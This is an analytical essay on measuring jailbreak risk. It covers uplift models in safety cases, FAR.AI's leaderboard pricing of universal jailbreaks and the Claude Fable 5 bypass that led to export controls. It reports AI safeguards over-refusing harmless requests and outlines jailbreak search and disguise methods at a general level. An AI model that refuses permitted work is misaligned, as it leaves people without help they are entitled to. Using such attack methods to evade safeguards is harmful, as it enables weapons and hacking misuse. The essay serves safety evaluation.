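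The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attackers. If the jailbreak doubled the number of attempts to 40 a year, the uplift would eventually reach 1.04.

Response time also affects the effort that ordinary evasion takes. The AI Security Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for the better protected of two systems, which is very little for someone willing to spend six months. But suppose an attacker needs help 60 days in a row, and each new jailbreak takes another seven hours to find. If the company repairs every jailbreak within a day, the attacker has to find 60 of them, which takes 420 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work. If each repair takes a month, the attacker needs only two jailbreaks and 14 hours. At current levels of protection, fast repairs may therefore add more to the attacker's effort than the difficulty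 of finding the first jailbreak does.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had seen no publicly known universal jailbreak for its strengthened safeguards since May 2025. This was better than its forecast, which allowed for one on up to one day in five. It did learn of private jailbreaks through its bounty programme and outside red teams. These "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and the latest had not yet been fixed. Anthropic had also given less priority to monitoring conversations after the fact because the results were not useful enough. Nine months earlier, it had counted this monitoring as a layer of defence.

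The bounty programme has more than 100 active participants a month, and Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak. That is more than the $30,000 that limits a novice in the example safety case, so someone who finds a jailbreak would earn more by reporting it than by selling it to a single novice. They could still earn more by selling it to several. (Effort can also be expressed directly in dollars, as in FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard.)

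### What rests on expert judgement

The finished safety case is a tree of claims, each with its evidence. For many of these claims, most of the evidence is that experts agree.

| Premise | Evidence in the example safety case |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk through only one route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| The request set represents what attackers would ask on that route | Expert assessment |
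| The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the deployed ones | A comparison, plus experts' view that three answers a day are all a novice can use |
| The penalty for account bans is not too high | A second red team, plus experts' allowance for illegal methods |
| The uplift model errs on the side of caution | Expert assessment of its assumptions and of every parameter |
| The simulation of sudden failure errs on the side of caution | Expert assessment |

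The request set is a weak point because it measures how well the safeguards cover the average route to harm, while attackers can choose the easiest. If there are ten ways to cause the harm and the safeguards cover nine of them well, a set that represents all ten fairly would show that the safeguards stop most requests. But attackers who discovered the tenth would all use it, and the uplift would return to 0.48. Clymer and colleagues recognise that full coverage is difficult when there are many routes. They suggest testing tasks that are especially easy, or especially close to harmless ones, because people who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest. Experts or experiments would still have to confirm that this is true.

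Even a good set of requests doesn't guarantee a valid measurement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety, and notes that Anthropic has described red teaming as a "qualitative approach". Anthropic's current bounty uses eight biology questions, which are enough to show whether a jailbreak is broadly useful but are a weak basis for a curve meant to describe months of work.

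The stronger premise is that red-teamers are, on average, more competent than novices and at least as well equipped and motivated. If so, they evade the safeguards faster than novices would, and the estimate of harm is too high, which is the safer error. A developer could check this by giving a few novices the same requests and comparing their times with the red team's.

But the comparison is between individuals, and novices need no skill once someone else has posted a jailbreak. The red team may search for posted jailbreaks, but the evaluation would then register the failure only after it had happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the pace of development makes it difficult to test safeguards under realistic conditions and to collect systematic data on how well they work.

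The assumption that threats are slow matters most, because both the effort needed to evade the safeguards and the time available to respond depend on it. If a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, attackers have to get past the safeguards only briefly, and even a fast repair comes too late. Clymer and colleagues say their safety case is hard to make for such threats and leave them as an open question.

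For biological weapons, the assumption is plausible but unproven. Anthropic still relied on it in February 2026, but acknowledged that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help.

The assumption is already doubtful for hacking. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete on their own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models have since substantially exceeded that trend. If an AI agent can do in an afternoon what used to take a person weeks, taking a month to respond to a jailbreak is far too slow.

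The safety case also assumes that the safeguards stay on. The evidence for this is the developer's own commitments and that no outsider seems both able and motivated to remove them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The added risk may have been small, because contractors are not the general public, but neither red-teaming nor a bounty programme is designed to find this kind of failure inside the company. Anthropic's February report describes regular tests that its classifiers block the same prompts on different cloud platforms, but such tests can only detect failures on the platforms they include.

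Some users also have permission to work without the classifiers. Anthropic reported up to 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company and a few hundred others, as well as a separate service for cleared US government users. For these people E(r) is zero. A complete calculation would treat them as a separate group and include the probability that an attacker joins it or steals a member's access. Anthropic considers this route unlikely but "not implausible".

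### How uncertain the answer is

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Fairly modest changes to the invented example show how much the uncertainty matters.

| Change to the example | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| 40 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.16 |
| 40% of attackers persist for six months instead of 20% | 0.16 |
| The unguarded model gives a 10% chance of success after three months instead of six | 0.32 |
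| All three changes together | 1.28 |

The last figure is 16 times the first, although evading the safeguards still takes attackers three months. A change like the third can happen when a company releases a better model. Safeguards that were adequate for one model may therefore be inadequate for its successor, even if they are equally hard to evade.

None of these parameters is easy to measure. Developers learn about attempts mostly by catching them, and the misuse they catch may not be typical of the rest. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so we can't use them to estimate *a*.

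Larger trials are improving estimates of how much unguarded models help attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts graded them. This is a great improvement on trials with eight to ten people per group. But p_pre is the chance that an attack succeeds, which depends on more than a good plan. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the results of such trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do, and that people often rely on them without knowing when a study's assumptions stop holding.

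Researchers have since tried similar calculations for real AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted hacking, and in seven of them the best AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. The researchers describe the values as tentative and publish them partly to invite criticism.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) goes further and compares its estimates with a limit of $1 billion of added harm a year. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, released with safety filters, the estimated added harm is $7.9 billion, $39.3 billion or $78.7 billion a year, depending on whether the assumed baseline is $100 billion, $500 billion or $1 trillion. Although the estimates vary tenfold, all three exceed the limit, so the choice among these baselines does not change the verdict. Unlike Clymer and colleagues'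 estimate, the paper's estimates also allow for AI increasing the number of attempts.

A developer with an uncertain estimate can choose cautious values throughout, but Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. This seems right for comparing safeguards, because the number of attempts and the harm per success multiply every term and so cancel out of any ratio. In the invented example, the safeguards remove five sixths of the uplift whether there are 20 attempts a year or 2,000. A company can use such ratios to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on better classifiers, faster repairs or stricter identity checks.

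Showing that harm stays below T is much harder, because the attempts and the harm don't cancel out. As an example of an objective, Buhl and colleagues give a yearly probability below one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. With 20 attempts a year, the model could add at most five in a billion to each attempt's chance of success. Expert judgement can't distinguish five in a billion from five in a million, so a limit that strict would bring back the aviation engineers' problem. A looser limit is easier to support, but someone has to defend the amount of harm it permits.

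Outsiders can at least challenge the argument before a company relies on it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case wrote three "counter-cases", each a structured argument that one important part of the original was inadequate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends the practice as a way to find new doubts and draw the developer into debate. A counter-case to the example safety case would probably start with fast attacks, where Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument doesn't work.

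## The AI Security Leaderboard: putting a price on finding a jailbreak

The example safety case depends on how long attackers need to get past the safeguards, and measuring that for a single model can take a red team months. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI measured something that takes less work, the amount an attacker would spend on usage fees to find a universal jailbreak. Its report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, covers Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI.

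### Fifteen hundred attacks on four models

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software that combines them into complete attacks. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose.

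Trying every attack on every request and every model would have taken more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI used a three-stage filter. In each domain, an attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests, and FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. The filter misses few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works 75% of the time would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time.

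| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

Each of these jailbreaks is universal in at least one domain, but none is universal in biology, not even those against Grok and Gemini. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said this is because all the developers started with biology, and safeguards take about a year to mature.

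Ordinary testing would barely have distinguished the four models. When FAR.AI made each request ten times without a jailbreak, Fable 5 never complied, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each complied with one of the 360 requests, and Grok with 15.

Grok and Gemini also served as positive controls. The same attacks broke them hundreds of times, so the zeros for the other two models can't be due to a faulty toolkit. If Fable 5 had been as vulnerable as Gemini, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks would have been about one in 77 million. The result is therefore very strong evidence of a difference between the models.

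### What the dollar figures measure

The prices of $58 and $278 are simple averages, the money FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. They imply a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea aren't worth much more than the idea itself. In an appendix, FAR.AI therefore estimates the expected cost to an attacker who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

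expected cost = c · [8 + s(103 − 8)] · (n / W) · r

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker first tries each attack on eight requests, then runs the fraction s that do well through a full test of 103 requests. W is the expected number of attacks in the pool of n that would pass both tests, so the attacker has to try n/W attacks on average. The factor r, which is at least 1, raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-duplicates.

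| Method of calculation | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending divided by jailbreaks found | $58 | $278 | No jailbreaks to divide by |
| Expected cost with the eight-request screen | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Above $14,200 |
| Expected cost without the screen | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | Above $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover the four domains other than biology. All three methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), names hacking as Grok's weakest domain, at $24. Under the expected-cost method with the screen, hacking is the most expensive of Grok's four domains, at $206.

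When a search finds nothing, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then replaces W with −ln 0.05, or about 3, which is the rule of three. If 1,000 attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than three in a thousand work, so an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that works. Running the full test on 333 attacks takes about 34,300 attempts, so a total of $14,200 works out to about 41 cents per attempt.

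FAR.AI says it is 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 if a universal jailbreak exists. This claim is too strong, because the bound applies to the average cost and some attackers will spend less. If exactly one attack in 333 worked, 63% of attackers would find a working one for less than the average cost. About a quarter would find one within their first 100 tries, for under $4,300.

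FAR.AI also gives the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain where it found no jailbreak, including Grok and Gemini in biology, although companies charge different prices. The figure is the same with and without the eight-request screen, even though the screen should lower an attacker's costs. It cuts Gemini's median cost from $3,300 to $393, and it should save even more on a model that defeats nearly every attack, because the attacker would abandon almost all of them after eight attempts instead of 103. By FAR.AI's formula, the lower bound for an attacker using the screen would be nearer $1,100.

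FAR.AI's claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" also compares a simple average for Grok with a lower bound for Claude and GPT that was calculated differently. With the screen excluded from both figures, the gap is at least 15 to 20 times, and it may be far larger because the Claude and GPT figure is only a minimum.

These prices exclude the attacker's time and the cost of building the toolkit and replacing banned accounts. But someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum pays nothing to find it.

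### What zero in a thousand leaves open

By the same statistics, the toolkit's pool of 100 million attacks could still contain as many as 300,000 to 380,000 universal jailbreaks for Fable 5. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of attacks that work, and the slightly different method that FAR.AI uses for its charts gives 0.38%.

This calculation assumes that every attack in the pool was equally likely to be drawn, which FAR.AI's sampling doesn't guarantee. Every attack is built around one of 23 core strategies, and the software spread its draws evenly over the strategies, choosing the other parts at random. If each strategy allows about the same number of combinations, the limit of 0.3% holds. If some allow many more than others, the limit could be higher, because each strategy got only about 43 draws. If one strategy accounted for almost the whole pool, the limit would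 be about 7%, or seven million attacks.

The expert-guided attacks weren't a random sample, so they don't directly limit the share of the pool that could be jailbreaks, but their failure is probably more informative than the failure of random attacks. Against Grok, 77% of them were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. If the expert's choices were 12 times as effective as random ones against Fable 5 too, 500 failures would be equivalent to about 6,000 random failures. The upper limit would then fall to 0.05% of the pool, which could still mean 50,000 jailbreaks. The factor of 12 is a guess, because nobody has measured it on a model that the expert could not break.

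### The grader's misses

FAR.AI used a small language model to decide whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information on a checklist. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to test this grader. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, but missed 23.6% of the successes.

A miss rate of that size can push a successful attack below the 75% pass mark. If an attack worked on 90% of requests and the grader missed 23.6% of its successes, the attack would score about 69% and FAR.AI would not count it as universal. It would have to work on 98% of requests to score 75%.

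In biology the grader missed 20 of 60 real successes, so an attack that worked on every request would score only 67% on average. If the misses were independent, such an attack would reach the pass mark less than one time in ten. These estimates may be too low, because the grader probably misses borderline answers more often than detailed ones, and it accepted ten universal jailbreaks in biology for an older model, Grok 4.3. Even so, the zeros in biology are weaker evidence than those in hacking, where the grader missed only 11% of real successes.

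FAR.AI argues that the misses don't affect comparisons between models, since the grader's error rates are similar across them. But the miss rate was measured only on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Staff also labelled 200 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They first marked five from GPT-5.5 as successes that the grader had missed, then reversed all five on a blind second look. That left no successes in the sample, so they couldn't calculate a miss rate for either model. Still, the sample makes it unlikely that the grader was overlooking many jailbreaks.

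### The attackers FAR.AI left out

FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which query a model repeatedly and change in response to its answers. These attacks work especially well against the most robust models, but each needs its own search, which would have been too expensive to repeat across so many attacks and requests. The leaderboard therefore doesn't measure how well models resist adaptive attacks.

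FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 using fixed attacks. Franco (2026), in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models*, concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The two studies may count successes differently, but FAR.AI's attacks also put no sustained pressure on a model. FAR.AI excluded attacks that can succeed where fixed ones fail, such as the UK AI Security Institute's automated technique, which got past Anthropic's classifiers.

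Gleave does not dispute this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that with enough effort people can still find a universal jailbreak for all of these models. According to the programme's notes, a determined expert would need weeks to find one for OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Two weeks of work at $200 an hour would cost $16,000, which is close to FAR.AI's bound. The match is a coincidence, because the bound describes an attacker who keeps drawing random combinations from a fixed toolkit, whereas an expert learns from each refusal.

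### Failing is informative, passing is not

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI intends the standard to work in one direction only:

adequate safeguards ⇒ the model withstands these attacks

so

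the model fails ⇒ its safeguards are inadequate.

If the model passes, it doesn't follow that its safeguards are adequate. A driving test that consisted only of reading a number plate would have the same limitation. It could identify people who shouldn't drive because they can't read the plate, but it couldn't show that everyone else should be licensed.

Failing the standard is unusually good evidence that safeguards are inadequate, because hardly any threat model assumes attackers who can't afford $58. A developer also can't call the standard unreasonable, because two competitors met it with publicly described defences. However, FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. A failure therefore proves that the safeguards didn't hold, but how much harm could follow still depends on how accurate the model's answers are.

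The standard also avoids the accumulation of measures that Herley described, because it doesn't prescribe a classifier or any other safeguard. A developer whose system withstood the attacks with fewer safeguards could remove the rest.

A shared floor is useful because developers currently disagree about what counts as serious. Gleave said that when FAR.AI reported what it considers a high-severity universal jailbreak to one company, the company replied that fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another company treated the same kind of output as a top priority. Attackers can also switch models, so strengthening the weakest safeguards may prevent more harm than further improving the strongest.

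People could mistake a pass for a certificate of security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns against this, but also suggests that governments could require the standard in public procurement. Procurement officers need a yes or no, and after a few years of using the standard they are likely to read "has not failed" as "is secure". FAR.AI's tables already encourage this reading. They label any combination of model and domain "Strong" if the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak is above $5,000, and combinations where testers found none are assigned $14,200, so they automatically get the label. The launch statement also leaves out a qualification. It says that a $58 attack on Grok drew harmful information "across every domain we tested", but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

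Procurement would also give developers a reason to train specifically against the listed techniques. That would do some good, since criminals use the same techniques, but a pass would then be weaker evidence that a model resists attacks that aren't on the list. FAR.AI plans to revise the list periodically, which helps only if buyers insist on a recent result.

A developer can also pass by refusing too much. Anthropic's system blocked all 360 requests before Fable 5 could answer, even without a jailbreak, and Gleave said that it switched him to a less capable model when he asked how sake is fermented. The leaderboard doesn't count refusals of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. The index also tests whether the refusals hold up against common adversarial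 techniques. A procurement rule would need both the leaderboard's measurement and one like this.

On balance the floor seems worth having, because it identified two widely used models that almost anyone could break, and no developer's own safety report would have made that comparison. The risk that readers mistake a pass for a guarantee is manageable if whoever reports it also gives the date, the number of attacks and the kinds of attack left out, for example "No universal jailbreak in 1,500 fixed attacks, July 2026".

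The test date matters because a model's safeguards can soon become stronger or weaker. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June over a hacking jailbreak, which Anthropic then addressed, so FAR.AI tested the model only afterward. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks found in Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in it overall.

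FAR.AI promised to add new models on a rolling basis, with a separate standard for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In November it published a test of one open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, outside the leaderboard. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% under attack.

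Another company, Gray Swan, covers newer closed models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. These figures aren't comparable with FAR.AI's, since breaking a model once is much easier than finding a jailbreak that works on most of a domain. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon at least once within 12 attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra within 50.

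## Claude Fable 5: one reported bypass and a withdrawal of nearly three weeks

Claude Fable 5 withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026. A month earlier, the US government had imposed export controls on it over a single reported bypass, and Anthropic had withdrawn it for nearly three weeks. Officials and the company disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was, and they also seem to have meant different things by "adequate safeguards".

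### Release and withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its successor came out on 9 June in two versions, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to the selected organisations without the hacking safeguards. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers that pass most requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said the classifiers did this in fewer than 5% of sessions.

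Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarises the outside testers' results that Anthropic published.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty programme | About 100,000 attempts over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks for single, simpler tasks |
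| Private bounty programme | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs (Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards) | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | 30 publicly known techniques | No help with any single harmful request |
| Trajectory Labs (Opus 4.8 with an earlier version of the safeguards) | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days in all | A jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, later extended to tasks with several steps |

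The institute's result is the least reassuring, although its experts did not carry out a long attack from start to finish. They also warned that their testing window was short, so the time they took does not measure how robust the safeguards are. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets people use a model "as if its safeguards were not present". Nobody had found a jailbreak that met this strict definition, but Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the institute had "made progress towards one". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded that breaking the hacking safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

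Within days, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that it should not have helped with. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials.

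On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

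### The government's grounds

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The fullest public account from the government's side came from David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

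CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That inference is fair, but it doesn't establish what adversaries would gain from the bypass. The news outlet Semafor reported another motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

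The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes a better argument for the government's side. Anthropic itself had judged the unprotected model too dangerous to release, so if people could easily remove the safeguards, releasing Fable 5 amounted to releasing Mythos 5. The argument is sound, but it supports the government only if the Amazon researchers had removed the safeguards, rather than just getting a minor request past them.

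Before the decision, the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was suing it. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the decision. Senator Mark Warner accepted that some models might warrant export restrictions, but questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven this decision.

### The objections

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". This is probably right if a single bypass is enough for a recall, because by the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and narrow bypasses are easier to find.

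It is less clear that the government had adopted such a standard. Sacks described a nontrivial bypass that reached a cyberweapon. Later in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, so releases continued under closer control.

The most useful outside opinion came from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had shown her the Amazon report, and she said in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she thought no other outside expert had read it. The researchers had tested the model on code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. Moussouris concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, which it could not stop doing without becoming worse at defence. In an Atlantic article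 that Willison (2026) quotes, she said that Anthropic was not paying for her opinion.

SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that more than 100 security professionals also signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are skilled at hacking, but that GPT-5.5 and several other models have similar abilities. Moussouris acknowledged that colleagues who signed had not read the Amazon report. The letter is therefore weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence about what other tools can do.

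### What the report proved

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three weaker models (Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the security professionals made a similar claim about other models from their own experience.

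Let K be the set of tasks that the safeguards are set to block, and K* the smaller set of those tasks that no widely available tool can do. "The safeguards are adequate" can then mean either of two things:

No-bypass claim: ∀a ∈ A(T, B), attack a gets no task in K.

No-uplift claim: ∀a ∈ A(T, B), attack a gets no task in K*.

The Amazon researchers found an attack that got the model to perform a task in K, which refutes the no-bypass claim. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the task was not in K*, so the attack does not refute the no-uplift claim. Anthropic had never made the no-bypass claim. At launch it promised only to make universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

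The no-uplift claim passed an easy test, however. The researchers used known or planted flaws that weaker models could also find, so the results could not show whether the technique also unlocked capabilities unique to Mythos 5. A better experiment would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses. The no-uplift claim would be false if Fable 5 found about as many of these as Mythos 5, and would have passed a severe test if it found about as few as Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but its post does not report such an experiment.

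A harmless bypass can still be a warning that a dangerous one is near. How strong a warning it is depends on how many harmless requests the safeguards block. Suppose that the chance of a dangerous bypass within easy reach is 50%, and that if there is one, outsiders will also report a harmless bypass within days 90% of the time. If there is none, they may report a harmless bypass anyway. When the safeguards block many harmless requests, say that this happens 70% of the time. The report then raises the probability of a dangerous bypass only from 50% to 56%:

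0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%.

If the safeguards blocked few harmless requests, and the 70% were therefore 20%, the same report would raise the probability to 82%. Fable 5 blocked unusually many harmless requests, so the Amazon report should have worried officials less than the same report about a more permissive model would have.

The AI Security Institute's jailbreak was arguably more worrying, since it covered exploitation as well as discovery and worked for multi-step malicious tasks. Anthropic still said on 30 June that it considered all jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. That view is hard to reconcile with the institute's result unless weaker models could do those tasks too.

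Claims that a jailbreak exists also need checking. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Since Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block, an alarming answer in a Fable session may have come from the weaker model. One success proves a vulnerability only if someone has confirmed which model produced the output and that the output does what the finder claims.

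### The safety margin

Fable 5 blocked so many harmless requests because Anthropic had set its classifiers to stop requests that were probably harmless but might not be. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin and said it had made the margin much larger than for any earlier model. Most attacks that get past the classifiers should then get the model to answer only requests inside the margin.

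An invented example shows what the margin gains and costs. Suppose that a classifier gives each request a danger score. Scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution around 0, scores for harmful ones follow a normal distribution around 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The classifier blocks everything above a cutoff c. If an attacker can disguise harmful requests well enough to lower their scores by d, then

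share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − Φ(c)

share of harmful requests let through = Φ(c − 4 + d),

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative curve.

| Cutoff c | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through, no disguise | Harmful requests let through, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.13% | 16% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1 blocks seven times as many harmless requests. It reduces misses about 17-fold against attackers who use no disguise, but only about threefold against skilled attackers. Nobody knows how large d can get, because it depends on methods attackers have not invented yet. So although a wider margin makes a dangerous failure less likely, nobody can calculate by how much, whereas cryptographers can calculate how much security a longer key adds.

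Safeguards against hacking need a wide margin because the same request can be harmless or dangerous depending on the answer. In a later post, Anthropic said it wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 can find. When a programmer submits code, nobody knows yet which kind of flaw it contains. The classifiers can run after the model answers, but they must then determine whether another model would have found the same flaw.

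Users noticed the refusals immediately. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, as saying that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if the subject was remotely related to cybersecurity. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports the effect of refusals in another blocked field. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when the testers counted its refusals as failures.

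### The repair

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company said the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. It admitted that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. This partly supports Moussouris's prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defenders.

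The 99% figure applies to one technique as Amazon described it, but attackers can vary the technique or repeat it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in 69 attempts, though that many blocked requests might draw attention to the account.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats this claim and attributes it to Anthropic. According to *AISN #75*, officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. If CAISI did find even the old safeguards that strong, this is hard to reconcile with the order to restrict the model.

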